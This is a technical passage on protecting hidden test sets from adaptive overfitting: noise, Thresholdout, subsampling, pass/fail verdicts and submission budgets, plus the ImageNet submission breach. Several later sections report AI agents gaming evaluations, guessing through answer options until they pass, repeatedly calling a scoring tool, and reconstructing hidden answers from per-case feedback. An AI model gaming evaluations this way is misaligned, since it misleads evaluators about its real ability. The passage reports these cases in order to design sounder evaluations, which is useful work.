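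A differentially private answer can be long. A noisy score printed to twelve decimal places takes about 40 bits, and ten such scores would make the bound from counting transcripts useless. But the extra digits are mostly noise, so the submitter learns almost nothing about any prompt from them. Dwork and colleagues therefore call adding noise and coarsening "incomparable", although max-information lets an evaluator combine them.

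### Where the square comes from

For a fixed margin of error, the number of adaptive questions an evaluator can answer with n test items grows roughly in proportion to n if the answers are coarsened and n² if they are noisy. The rate for coarsened answers is linear because each bit of feedback requires a fixed number of extra items. Exact scores also have a linear rate. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) report in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* that answering k questions within a margin of α takes about k/α² items with exact averages but only about √k/α² with noisy ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

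The square root comes from the way small privacy losses add up:

1. One prompt changes a score by 1/n. If the evaluator adds noise of typical size σ, drawn from the Laplace distribution, each answer is private with ε = 1/(σn).
2. Each answer slightly raises or lowers the odds that a particular prompt is in the holdout. Over m answers, these changes partly cancel, like steps in a random walk, so their total is typically about √m·ε rather than m·ε.
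3. To keep the error within τ, the evaluator can afford noise of about τ and a total privacy loss of about τ. Setting √m/(τn) equal to τ gives m ≈ τ⁴n².

Without the cancellation, the last step would give m ≈ τ²n, the same linear rate as for bits. The composition theorem that Dwork and colleagues use to account for the cancellation allows a small probability δ′ that the total exceeds its bound. If δ′ is one in a million, the theorem improves on simple addition only after about 28 answers.

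The voting attack shows the same difference. The chance variations it exploits shrink as the holdout grows, while the evaluator can keep the noise the same size. The table shows how many submissions the attack needs for a 10-point gain, calculated with the same normal approximation. The noise has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, three times the sampling error on 2,000 items.

| Items in the holdout | Submissions needed with exact scores | Submissions needed with noisy scores |
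|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 180,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 18 million |

The lower bounds described earlier prevent efficient evaluators from improving much on the quadratic rate. Bassily and colleagues add that no differentially private method can beat their bounds for the kinds of questions they study. A significant improvement would need a weaker kind of stability or a different approach.

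### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score wastes protection on submissions that haven't overfitted. Thresholdout, a procedure by Dwork and colleagues, compares each model's score on the holdout with its score on a training set that the submitter can examine freely, and adds noise to the published score only when the two differ too much. For the honesty test, the training set would be a separate set of practice prompts.

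The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and adds Laplace noise of typical size 2σ to the threshold. For each submission, it then follows these steps:

1. If the budget is used up, it gives no answer.
2. It calculates the gap between the practice score and the holdout score.
3. It draws fresh noise of typical size 4σ and adds it to the noisy threshold.
4. If the gap is no larger than the result, it returns the practice score and leaves the budget unchanged.
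5. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise of typical size σ, takes one unit from the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a model scores 91% on the practice prompts and 90.35% on the holdout, the submitter will normally get back 91% and learn only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 97% on the practice prompts and 90% on the holdout, the submitter will normally get back a number near 90% and use up one unit of budget.

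The noise in Thresholdout's comparison prevents the trick that defeats rounding, in which a submitter first moves a model right up to a boundary. The submitter doesn't know exactly where Thresholdout's boundary is, and the noise moves it with every submission.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is accurate to within τ until the budget runs out. The total number of questions can be exponential in n, provided the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n². SparseValidate has a similar budget, but it grows only in proportion to n.

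However, the theorem's constants are far too large for the honesty test. For 200 questions, a 10-point margin and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.5 million items for each unit of budget. The bound with the square-root rate becomes better only when the budget reaches tens of thousands. With 2,000 items and the same 10-point margin, SparseValidate's rule allows 148 questions and stops at the fourth "yes".

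Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the theorem requires. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. The analyst then combined the strongest ones by majority vote, as the voting attack does with models. With 500 attributes, the resulting classifier's accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%.

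With Thresholdout set to a threshold of 4 points, the same analyst gained essentially nothing on the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because the procedure returns the training score when it differs from the holdout score by less than the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The results are averages over 100 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the experiments tested only one strategy on artificial data. They also don't show that noise was necessary, since they included no version that only coarsened the answers.

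### Short answers from random subsamples

Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, combines elements of both approaches. For each question, the evaluator draws w items at random from the holdout, calculates an answer from those items alone, and reports it without adding noise. The answer must have a small number of possible values, r. Blanc proves that T such questions remain accurate if n is at least of order

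w·√(T·r).

The smallest case is a yes-or-no answer about one random item. The evaluator can give roughly n² such answers, the same rate as with added noise.

Standard differential privacy can't explain this result. Suppose the holdout contains one prompt about a certain topic, and the submitter asks whether the drawn prompt is about that topic. The answer is "yes" with probability 1/n, but it could never be "yes" if the evaluator replaced that prompt with one on another topic. The definition therefore requires δ to be at least 1/n, and the usual proof then allows only about n questions. Blanc instead uses a measure that averages over which items are missing. Removing that one prompt has a large effect, but the chance that a randomly chosen item is that prompt is only 1/n.

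Blanc also shows that the mutual information between the holdout and all the answers is at most 4/n times the sum of w(r − 1) over all questions, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). Suppose the evaluator scores each model on 100 randomly drawn prompts from the honesty test, which count as 100 one-item questions. Each score has 101 possible values but reveals at most 0.29 bits on average, less than a third of what a verdict on the full test can reveal.

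| Submissions | Limit on average gain, 100-prompt scores | Limit on average gain, verdicts on all 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 points | 9.3 points |
| 200 | 10.0 points | 18.6 points |

With 200 submissions, the voting attack gains only about 2 points against the subsampled scores, compared with 10 against exact ones. The subsampled scores are less precise for an honest submitter, with a typical error of about 3 points near 90%, but the evaluator has to run only a twentieth of the test for each model. The evaluator can stop even earlier if the result is already clear, because Blanc's guarantee depends on the total number of items drawn.

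The limits in the table apply only to averages. Blanc also proves a bound for rare large errors when each question uses one item, but doesn't specify the bound's constant, so it can't be used to calculate a margin for 2,000 prompts. The evaluator must draw a new subsample for every question and keep the chosen prompts secret.

### Lucky scores and repeated questions

Any evaluator that relies on randomness will sometimes rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models have measured scores of 90% and 92%, and the evaluator adds noise of 3.4 points to each. The worse model will come out ahead about one time in three. Rounding to whole points would leave both scores unchanged, so it would always show the correct difference.

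A submitter can also have the same model scored many times and average the results. The average of 100 noisy scores has an error of only 0.34 points, which is small enough to restore much of the leakage that the noise was meant to prevent. The evaluator could store its answers and repeat them for identical models, but a submitter could make a trivial change each time. Differential privacy accounts for this by counting every repeat towards the total privacy loss, so the protection fails only if the evaluator doesn't limit the number of answers.

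Some submitters will resubmit the same model and keep its highest score. If a model is submitted ten times with noise of 3.4 points, its best score will be about 5 points too high on average. Added noise would therefore make resubmissions like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment more rewarding. Rounding doesn't reward resubmission if the model and grader are consistent. Thresholdout is less vulnerable to this than an evaluator that adds noise to every score, because each noisy score Thresholdout returns uses up some of its budget.

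### How large the holdout must be

Rogers and colleagues compared the proven guarantees for noisy answers with those for sample splitting, which uses fresh items for every question. Noise gave the stronger guarantees only when both the dataset and the number of questions were large. Their formula for Gaussian noise lets us compare the methods on the honesty test. The table gives the margin that covers every published score at 95% confidence, including the error from rounding or noise. The amount of noise is chosen to give the smallest margin.

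| Scores published | Fresh items for each score | Scores rounded to 5 points | Scores with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.5 points | 15.5 points |
| 10 | 12.2 points | 11.3 points | 24.1 points |
| 50 | 30.8 points | 22.1 points | 34.5 points |
| 200 | 67.0 points | 41.5 points | 48.1 points |

On a test of 2,000 items, noise starts to give a better guarantee than fresh samples at about 70 scores, but by then both margins are about 37 points. Rounding still gives a better guarantee than noise at 200 scores. So at this test size, coarsening has the stronger guarantee wherever either method's margin is small enough to be useful. Reducing the margin to 10 points at about 70 scores would take about 28,000 items, and reducing it to 5 points would take more than 110,000.

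Part of the problem is that the formula gives wide margins at high confidence levels. Its margin grows with the square root of 1/β, where β is the accepted risk of error, while the margin for fresh samples depends only on the logarithm of 1/β. Jung and colleagues have since improved this dependence, so the break-even point may be lower. But better proofs can't solve the whole problem. On 5,000 items, Rogers and colleagues found an attack whose typical error was within a factor of 2.5 of their bound, even after 50,000 questions.

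The gap between proven and observed accuracy was much larger for Thresholdout. With more than 5,000 items, it answered all 40,000 questions in one simulation to within 10 points, although the best proven bounds guaranteed nothing useful at those sizes. Only about 200 of the questions were difficult adaptive ones, and the experimenters had tuned each method to this pattern, so a more determined submitter might do more damage.

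Guess and Check, a method for testing guesses on separate data, can turn some of this practical success into a guarantee. With guesses from Gaussian noise, it outperformed both fresh samples and rounding from about 2,000 items upwards. With 8,000 or more items, guesses from Thresholdout allowed nearly 100 times as many questions as guesses from Gaussian noise. In both cases, the final check relies on counting transcripts, so the strongest results for noise at this scale also depend on limiting the number of bits.

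## What is lost when only pass or fail is reported?

On a test of 2,000 items, coarsening scores gives stronger guarantees than adding noise, and the coarsest useful answer is a single bit, "yes" or "no". An evaluator can use that bit to report whether a model's measured score reaches a fixed threshold chosen in advance, such as 90%, or whether it beats a moving threshold, the best score so far, as in the one-bit ladder. The two rules differ in how much they reveal and in what they hide.

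### How much a verdict reveals

If a fraction p of submissions pass, and the submitter can't predict which, a verdict carries on average

−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. The average is highest, at one full bit, when half of the submissions pass. At a pass rate of 5%, each pass carries 4.3 bits because it is so unexpected, but each fail carries less than 0.1, and the average is 0.29 bits. At a pass rate of 1%, it is 0.08.

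A hundred verdicts at a 5% pass rate therefore reveal about 29 bits on average. This is close to the 26-bit limit guaranteed by closing the test after the fifth pass. The 29-bit average is not guaranteed, because it depends on which models the submitter sends, and a fixed threshold doesn't stop anyone from sending models that pass half the time.

Suppose a submitter's model has a true score of 90% and guesses on 400 doubtful prompts. Variants that differ only in their guesses have scores that vary by about half a point, so about half of them pass if the pass mark is 90%. The voting attack uses only one bit from each score, whether the variant passed, so it gains as much from 200 verdicts as from 200 exact scores, a little over 4 points.

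If the variants averaged 89% instead, about one in 40 would pass, and the gain would fall to about 2 points. If they averaged 88%, a variant would have to score about four standard deviations above its average by luck to pass, and the submitter would learn almost nothing from 200 verdicts. A pass mark therefore protects the holdout well when it is out of the submitter's reach, but not when it is far below the submitter's ability, because the submitter can make a good model deliberately dishonest on some prompts until it passes about half the time.

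A moving threshold makes passes rare because each pass raises the threshold. Suppose someone submits 50 equally good models whose sampling errors are independent. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the tenth 1 in 10, and the fiftieth 1 in 50. On average there are 4.5 improvements, counting the first model, and the 50 answers carry about 15.5 bits. With a fixed threshold that half of the models pass, they would carry 50 bits. The one-bit ladder still needs its cap on improvements, because a submitter can deliberately start with a poor model to make later passes more likely.

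### Errors near the pass mark

A 90% pass mark on the honesty test means 1,800 honest answers. The table shows how often a model fixed in advance would pass, and how much, on average, a submitter who already knew the model's true score would learn about the holdout from the verdict.

| True score | Chance of passing | Average information about the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.3% | 0.03 bits |
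| 89% | 8% | 0.40 bits |
| 89.5% | 25% | 0.80 bits |
| 90% | 52% | 1.00 bits |
| 90.5% | 79% | 0.74 bits |
| 91% | 94% | 0.31 bits |
| 92% | over 99.9% | under 0.01 bits |

A model one point above the mark fails about 6% of the time, and a model one point below it passes about 8% of the time. The verdict is least reliable and reveals the most about the holdout when a model is very close to the mark, because the outcome then depends mainly on which prompts the evaluator happened to draw.

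An evaluator that worries more about false passes than false fails can raise the pass mark. To keep the chance of a pass below 5% for a model with a true score of 90%, it must require 1,823 honest answers, or 91.15%. A model then needs a true score of about 92.1% to pass 95% of the time. Good models with true scores between 90% and 92.1% are therefore more likely to fail than they were under the lower mark. With four times as many items, this range would be about half as wide.

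Repeated attempts change these odds. If a submitter sends in ten different models, each with a true score of 89% and independent sampling errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 57%. Simple retrying helps a worse model much less. At a true score of 88%, the submitter would need about 300 models for the same chance. An evaluator that allows ten attempts and stops at the first pass can still guarantee a minimum true score, because only ten models could have been the one that passed. The margin is 3.9 points, so a model that scores 90% has a true score of at least 86.1% with 95% confidence.

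The moving threshold causes a different error, because the leading model's measured score is usually too high by chance. After ten models with a true score of 90% and independent errors, the best measured score is about one point too high. A new model with a true score of 91% then beats it only about half the time, although it would pass a fixed 90% threshold 94% of the time. In practice, successive models share many of their mistakes, so much of this chance error cancels out when their scores are compared.

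### What the submitter no longer learns

With a fixed threshold, the submitter can't rank models that get the same result. Models at 93% and 98% both pass, and models at 60% and 85% both fail. A submitter who has raised a model from 60% to 85% therefore can't tell from the result that it has improved.

Reporting only pass or fail also hides regressions that stay above the pass mark. If a change to the training method lowers a model's true score from 97% to 92%, the rate of dishonest answers more than doubles, from 3% to 8%. The new model will still pass more than 999 times in 1,000, so nobody who sees only the verdicts, including the submitter, will notice the drop.

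A moving threshold gives a partial ranking. Each new best model has a higher measured score than all earlier ones, although its lead may be a single prompt. As with the Ladder, a model that narrowly misses gets the same answer as one that scores far lower. The submitter does learn when a model is no better than the best so far, which a fixed threshold would hide if both models passed. But a moving threshold doesn't reveal the score itself. A run of seven improvements could end at 60% or at 98%, so the submitter can't tell from the answers alone whether a model is honest enough to deploy.

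A similar loss can occur inside the test, when a grader reduces its judgment of each answer to pass or fail. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) studied this for language models that act as judges during training. Cole treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff, so the verdict stays the same if the score moves without crossing the cutoff. Cole stretched the scores on one criterion at a time in a statistical model fitted to one judge's grades on mathematics and science problems. None of these 14 changes could be seen in the pass-or-fail verdicts, but all of them could be seen when the judge used three grades.

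Cole recommends grading each criterion as fully, partially or not met. The result behind this recommendation assumes normally distributed scores and concerns training rewards, where nobody is counting bits. On a hidden test, adding a third grade raises the most a verdict can reveal from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. If the evaluator of the honesty test reported "below 80%", "80% to 90%" or "90% and above", the submitter would see the rise from 60% to 85%, but still not the fall from 97% to 92%. Cole also shows that even continuous scores cannot distinguish real improvement from a change that lifts every criterion in proportion to its sensitivity to overall quality.

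### Research agents with one-bit feedback

These losses would matter less if submitters made little use of the missing detail, and a theoretical result suggests this is possible. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) studies the search for the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped function, using either noisy values of the function or yes-or-no answers, probably correct, about whether one point is lower than another. In both cases, the error can shrink as fast as one over the square root of the number of queries, but no faster. Comparisons are worse than values by at most a constant or a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. But model development is seldom so smooth, and the searcher may compare any two points, whereas the one-bit ladder compares each model only with the current best.

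Bertran and colleagues studied the question on real machine-learning work, using research agents that ran Claude Opus in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each agent received a description of the task, training data and a basic training script. It then repeatedly changed the script, trained a model and submitted it for evaluation. The agents had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them.

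The eight datasets covered a wide range of tasks:

- predicting incomes from census records
- classifying synthetic gene-expression data
- judging the sentiment of short texts (SST-2)
- recognising images, in two benchmarks (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet)
- generating images with a diffusion model
- modelling language (WikiText-103)
- predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer

The experimenters used two hidden sets for each task. The agents received feedback from one, which makes it the holdout in the sense used here, though the experimenters call it the validation set. They gave no feedback from the other, a set of fresh data, and used it only to check the results afterwards. In one condition the agent received a numerical score for each model, and in the other only "improved" or "did not improve". They ran each condition three times on each dataset.

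On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on the fresh data. With only three runs per condition, the small advantages could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that removing the numbers caused no visible loss.

The one-bit runs also had a guarantee on the five classification tasks, where every item is either right or wrong. The experimenters calculated 95% intervals from their limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements, using the sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scores. The table gives the last improvement on each task. The half-width is the larger distance from the measured score to either end of the interval.

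| Task | Items in the holdout | Improvements | Final accuracy | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

Across all the improvements, the intervals' half-widths ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. Scores on the holdout and the fresh data differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, and all of these gaps lay inside the intervals. Some intervals for earlier and later models didn't overlap, so at least part of the progress was real.

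Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because the agents were choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a comparison. Their figures support this. On the gene-expression data, the first model in a run with numerical scores was right about 57% of the time on fresh data, and the last one-bit model was right about 75% of the time on the holdout. The difference averages about 3 points for each of six further improvements, roughly ten times the sampling error. For census incomes, the improvements averaged about 0.6 points, still more than three times the sampling error on 50,000 items. On the honesty test, the sampling error is about 0.7 points for scores near 90%, so an improvement of 0.6 points would be much harder to distinguish from luck unless the two models shared most of their mistakes.

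The agents could also set aside some of their training data and score their own models on it as precisely as they liked. A submitter to the honesty test may have no practice prompts that resemble the hidden ones, and would then depend far more on the evaluator's pass-or-fail bit.

On four of the five certified tasks, the run ended at the improvement limit, so any further gains the agents might have made are unknown. All eight were ordinary machine-learning tasks, with no safety metric among them, and a single family of models did all the research. The experiment gives good evidence that capable agents can make progress on such tasks from one-bit comparisons. How they would fare on a measure like honesty is an open question. (In the same study, fresh agents could mostly reproduce the numerical-score results from very short written instructions, which also suggests that the successful strategies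 were simple.)

### Searching for an answer that passes

A second experiment, in *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), suggests the opposite. It gave agents 97 long tasks in computational biology, divided into 662 subtasks with known answers. In one mode, an agent whose answer scored below 0.7 out of 1 could try again, with up to three attempts in total. By default, the agent learned only that its score was below the threshold. This is fixed-threshold feedback, applied to one question at a time.

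The retries raised average scores by 0.09 to 0.13 for every combination of model and software. But Shaked and Nagisetty warn that any signal of failure lets an agent search for an answer that passes instead of correcting its analysis. They saw that agents tended to guess through the options when a subtask had a fixed list of them. With four options and one right answer, three different guesses succeed 75% of the time without any analysis. Shaked and Nagisetty left these 177 subtasks out of their comparison of successive attempts, but the overall gains include them.

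Other subtasks allow less obvious searches, such as loosening a statistical cutoff until a list of genes passes. Shaked and Nagisetty therefore treat the gains as an upper limit on how much the feedback helped agents recover. They didn't measure how much of the gain came from guessing, and their observation about the fixed lists is anecdotal. They suggest comparing the results with retries without feedback.

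Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, made such a comparison on other tasks. On questions that required specialist reasoning, models told only that their answer had failed fixed 34.4% of the unmet requirements, while models that started again without feedback fixed 36.5%. Critiques written with knowledge of the grading criteria raised the figure to 73.8%. On two sets of programming problems, though, a bare failure message helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems within five attempts than it did in five independent attempts. For two other models, the message made a difference of at most 3.3 points.

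Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out for itself why its code had failed. This fits the results of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents could also examine their own models. A pass-or-fail bit is useful to a submitter who can generate good explanations for a failure once told of it. Without that ability, a submitter can do little but try something else.

Agents don't always exploit feedback when they can. In one study, agents could call a tool that scored their work against the test labels, which gave them more feedback than a pass or fail result. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) classes 210 of the 4,800 runs, or 4.4%, as probable searches for a higher score. In these runs, the agent called the tool at least five times, and at least half of the repeated calls came after it had edited files without running any code again. Almost none of these runs were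 on multiple-choice astronomy questions, where changing one answer at a time would have been easiest. The rate reached 10% to 15% on a task of estimating redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects, and one agent called the tool 111 times. This definition would miss subtler searches.

### When each finding should apply

The biggest difference between the two experiments is how many items each bit covers. In Bertran and colleagues' study, each verdict covered at least 5,000 items, so no guess about a single item could change it much. In OmicsBench, each verdict covered one subtask, and a failed attempt could eliminate one of a handful of possible answers. More detailed feedback on individual items is even riskier. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that an agent used the error on each test case to reconstruct the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. The benchmark's designers then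 combined or reduced such feedback and limited submissions.

The effect of a lucky guess also depends on whether the threshold is fixed or moving. If it is fixed, the search ends successfully once a guess passes, however the agent arrived at it. If it moves, a model that passes by luck raises the threshold for the next one, and the limit on improvements restricts how often this can happen.

The encouraging result should apply to tests where each bit covers thousands of items, real improvements are larger than the sampling error, and submitters have their own data to learn from. The warning should apply where each verdict covers only one or a few questions, there are few plausible answers, and retries carry no penalty. The honesty test falls between these cases. Its verdict covers 2,000 prompts, so nobody can pass by guessing a single answer, but a submitter with several models just below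 a fixed mark can probably get one to pass by submitting them all.

An evaluator can use both kinds of threshold on the same holdout, reporting "improved" or "not improved" during development and comparing only the final model with a fixed pass mark. The final verdict doesn't widen that model's margin, because the submitter chose the model before seeing it. The verdict affects later margins only if the submitter uses it to build another model for the same test.

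## How many evaluations can a test set afford?

Competitions and benchmarks usually cap the number of submissions, but this is a poor measure of how much information about the holdout is revealed. One exact score on the honesty test can carry as many bits as 11 pass-or-fail verdicts. An evaluator should therefore cap the total number of bits revealed. The number of evaluations allowed then depends on the form of the answer, such as an exact score or a pass-or-fail verdict.

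Suppose the evaluator answers 100 submissions. The table compares four forms of answer at 95% confidence, using the bound from counting transcripts.

| Answer to each submission | Bits in 100 answers | Margin with 2,000 items | Items needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1,097 | 43.7 points | about 249,000 |
| Score to the nearest 5 points | 439 | 27.8 points | about 62,000 |
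| Pass or fail | 100 | 13.5 points | about 15,000 |
| Pass or fail, closing after the fifth pass | 26 | 7.4 points | about 4,400 |

Exact scores need so many items partly because a larger test has more possible scores. With 249,000 items, each score could carry 18 bits instead of 11. Reusing a holdout that large makes no sense, since 100 fresh samples of 738 items would take only 73,800 items. Rounding scores to the nearest 5 points needs slightly fewer than 73,800, but it can move a published score by up to 2.5 points. Only the two pass-or-fail schemes need far fewer items than fresh samples would.

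An evaluator can guarantee these margins, but the known attacks do less damage. A submitter whose models only guess would gain about 9 points by weighted voting with 100 exact scores, and about 7 with 100 verdicts. Switching from exact scores to verdicts therefore cuts the guaranteed margin by more than two-thirds but reduces this attacker's gain only slightly. If the test closed after the fifth pass, the attacker would usually get about ten submissions and gain about 2 points. An evaluator worried only about voting attacks could reasonably be less strict than the table suggests.

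### What a budget buys

The evaluator sets a budget by deciding how wide a margin it can tolerate. On 2,000 items, a 5-point margin allows 9 bits of feedback and a 10-point margin allows 52.

| Form of answer | Evaluations within 9 bits | Evaluations within 52 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 4 |
| Score to the nearest point | 1 | 7 |
| Score to the nearest 5 points | 2 | 11 |
| Pass or fail | 9 | 52 |
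| Pass or fail, closing after the fifth pass | 9 | about 3,700 |

Even with a budget of zero, the evaluator can publish the final model's exact score and then close the test, because the budget covers only answers that the submitter can still act on.

Closing the test after the fifth pass doesn't increase the number of verdicts the smaller budget allows, because most sequences of nine verdicts contain five passes or fewer. Closing it after the first pass would allow 549 verdicts for the same 9 bits. But the submitter would then see only fails until the test closed, which is of little use to someone trying to learn what works.

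The evaluator can also mix the forms. Two exact scores and 30 verdicts fit into 52 bits, so a submitter could get one exact score at the start, another halfway through, and verdicts the rest of the time. The submitter can also choose the form of each answer along the way, as long as the total stays within the budget.

Exact scores are seldom worth the extra bits. Rounding to half a point adds almost no error, as we saw earlier, and 52 bits are enough for six rounded scores but only four exact ones. Batches often make better use of a small budget. If the submitter sends in 32 models together and the evaluator names only the best, the answer uses 5 bits, whereas 32 separate verdicts would use 32. Ten batches would cover 320 models with 50 bits. However, the submitter learns nothing more about the other 31 models in a batch, and luck helps determine which model wins. Among 32 equally good models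 near 90%, with independent errors, the winner's measured score would be about 1.4 points too high on average.

Whether a few precise answers or many coarse ones are more useful depends mostly on what other evidence the submitter has. Someone with good practice prompts can rank models on those and needs the holdout mainly to check that the practice scores are about right, which a few scores rounded to half a point are suited to do. Someone without practice prompts has to use the holdout to find out which ideas work at all, and will probably make more progress with verdicts or batches.

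### When submitters share answers

Everyone who acts on the same answers shares one budget. Suppose five teams each get ten verdicts on the honesty test. If they keep their verdicts to themselves, each team's final model depends on 10 bits, and a margin of 5.5 points covers all five final models at once. If they share everything, any final model could depend on all 50 bits, and the margin rises to 9.8 points.

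A public leaderboard makes this kind of sharing automatic. The evaluator could instead show each team only its own answers and publish the standings when the competition ends. Teams then couldn't learn from one another through the leaderboard, but they could still talk to each other.

Competition rules address one form of sharing, the merger of two teams. The rules of AIcrowd's student competition *EPFL Machine Learning Project 1* let teams merge only if their combined submissions don't exceed what a single team could have made by that date. If the limit were five a day, two participants could merge after 30 days only if they had made no more than 150 submissions between them. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* sets a similar condition and also counts the members' earlier submissions against the new team's limit for the whole competition. Both platforms forbid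 anyone to hold more than one account.

Not every competition limits the combined number of submissions when teams merge. In a 2022 forum thread, *Is there a limit on the total number of submissions when merging teams?*, AIcrowd's staff said that one challenge had no such limit and relied on a deadline for team changes. Until that deadline, four people who had each used a full submission allowance could merge and have four times as many scores as any single team.

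Even a strict merger rule does not account for what participants learn in public. The EPFL competition bans private sharing between teams but allows anyone to post code on the forum. This is fairer to the participants, but it does not protect the holdout, because code tuned against the holdout gives every reader information about its items.

### Daily limits and a famous breach

Most platforms limit submissions by the day. According to a guide from Packt, each Kaggle competition's rules set how many submissions a participant may make per day and how many final solutions they may choose. A daily limit slows the submitter down, but the total keeps growing until the competition ends. Five a day for 90 days is 450 submissions. With exact scores on 2,000 items, a submitter could use these to gain about 18 points by weighted voting, and the guaranteed margin is more than 90 points, which is too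 wide to be useful.

The limit on final solutions works much better because it applies to fresh data. If a participant may choose two solutions and keep the better result, the comparison reveals one bit, and the margin on 2,000 fresh items rises only from 3.0 to 3.3 points.

Some organisers cap the total number of submissions instead. In *what is the maximum number of submission per day?*, a forum thread on the biomedical research platform Synapse, the organisers of one challenge explained that each team had five scored submissions for the whole challenge, not counting invalid ones. Exempting invalid submissions is harmless as long as the validity check depends only on a file's format and not on the hidden answers. Five exact scores on the honesty test would carry 55 bits, for a margin of 10.2 points.

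A cap on submissions also needs some way to tell submitters apart. ImageNet (2015), the organisation behind the image-recognition challenge, reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit of two submissions a week allowed about 48 over that period. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

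The organisers thought this gave the team two advantages. It could pick the best of many very similar models by test score, for a small but possibly significant gain. It could also use the test data to decide which methods to develop further. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to submit again for 12 months.

We can roughly estimate how much the team gained by picking its best model. On 50,000 images, as in the ImageNet attack by Feldman and colleagues, a model that is right 95% of the time has a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points. The best of 200 such models would score about 0.3 points too high if their errors were independent, and less if the models were very similar. That is small, but the gap between leading teams on a mature benchmark may be no larger. The second advantage is harder to estimate because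 it depends on what the team did with the answers.

Ren Wu, who signed the team's apology, also offered a defence. ImageNet's first notice had quoted the rule as "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". According to *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, Wu read "you" as one person and pointed out that the team's paper had five authors. On that reading, the team could have made nearly 240 submissions over the period, so its total of about 200 would have been within the rule. But the limit for five people would have been ten a week, and the burst in March would still have exceeded it. AIwire (2015) reports that Baidu's own inquiry found a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and that the company let Wu go.

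Either reading has the same effect on the holdout, because five authors who build one model together act on the same answers, and the bits add up however the organisers count the people. The official limit wasn't strict either. On 50,000 images, 48 exact scores would have carried about 750 bits, enough to widen the guaranteed margin to 7.2 points.

### Retiring a holdout

Once a holdout's budget is used up, the evaluator has to stop answering from it. A new holdout starts with a full budget if the evaluator draws its items independently of the old ones. Submitters can keep the models they built with the old answers, because those answers reveal nothing about which new items the evaluator drew. The evaluator can also publish the retired prompts for submitters to practice on, so they depend less on the next holdout.

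A replacement holdout also lets the evaluator check the old scores. Before answering any queries from the new holdout, the evaluator can score the last leading model on it. The difference between the model's two scores estimates how far it had overfitted to the old holdout. For a model near 90% on two sets of 2,000 prompts, chance alone produces a difference of about one point, so the comparison would reveal a gap of 3 or 4 points but not one of half a point.

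Retiring test sets frequently takes more prompts for the same amount of feedback. With 20,000 prompts and a 5-point margin, a single holdout allows about 139 bits, while ten holdouts of 2,000 allow 9 bits each, or about 90 in all. The total is lower because each set needs 738 prompts before it can allow any feedback. Each set also carries its own 5% risk of a miss. However, if someone leaks or steals the prompts in use, an evaluator with ten sets loses only one of them.

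The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, takes a softer approach. It releases a new version roughly once a year so that fresh tasks become the main measure of leading models, but it still tests new models on the older versions. It tests leading commercial models on a semi-private set and reserves a private set for its prize competition. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, so it requires the developer to agree not to retain any data. It acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time, and it counts new versions as one of its two main defences.

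Its policy sets no number of evaluations, but several of its rules keep the number down:

- Developers should not treat the tests as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback.
- The foundation chooses which models to test, and accepts commercial services only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month.
- It publishes the result of a single run without averaging over several, and spends at most $10,000 on it.

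The revenue rule would make it hard to repeat what happened at ImageNet, because nobody can make up 30 companies with that much revenue. The foundation justifies the rule differently, saying that such companies face commercial pressure to build models that work beyond the benchmark.

These controls matter because the hidden sets are small. The semi-private set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If each task counts as right or wrong, the margin for one model fixed in advance is already 12.4 points, and a 15-point margin would allow only two verdicts. That is too little feedback to be useful, so the foundation has to rely on agreements, selection and new versions.

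The foundation also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models may overfit to the public tasks because anyone can train on them. The foundation treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked too, but this signal is ambiguous because the gap also has to shrink as models approach 100% on both sets.

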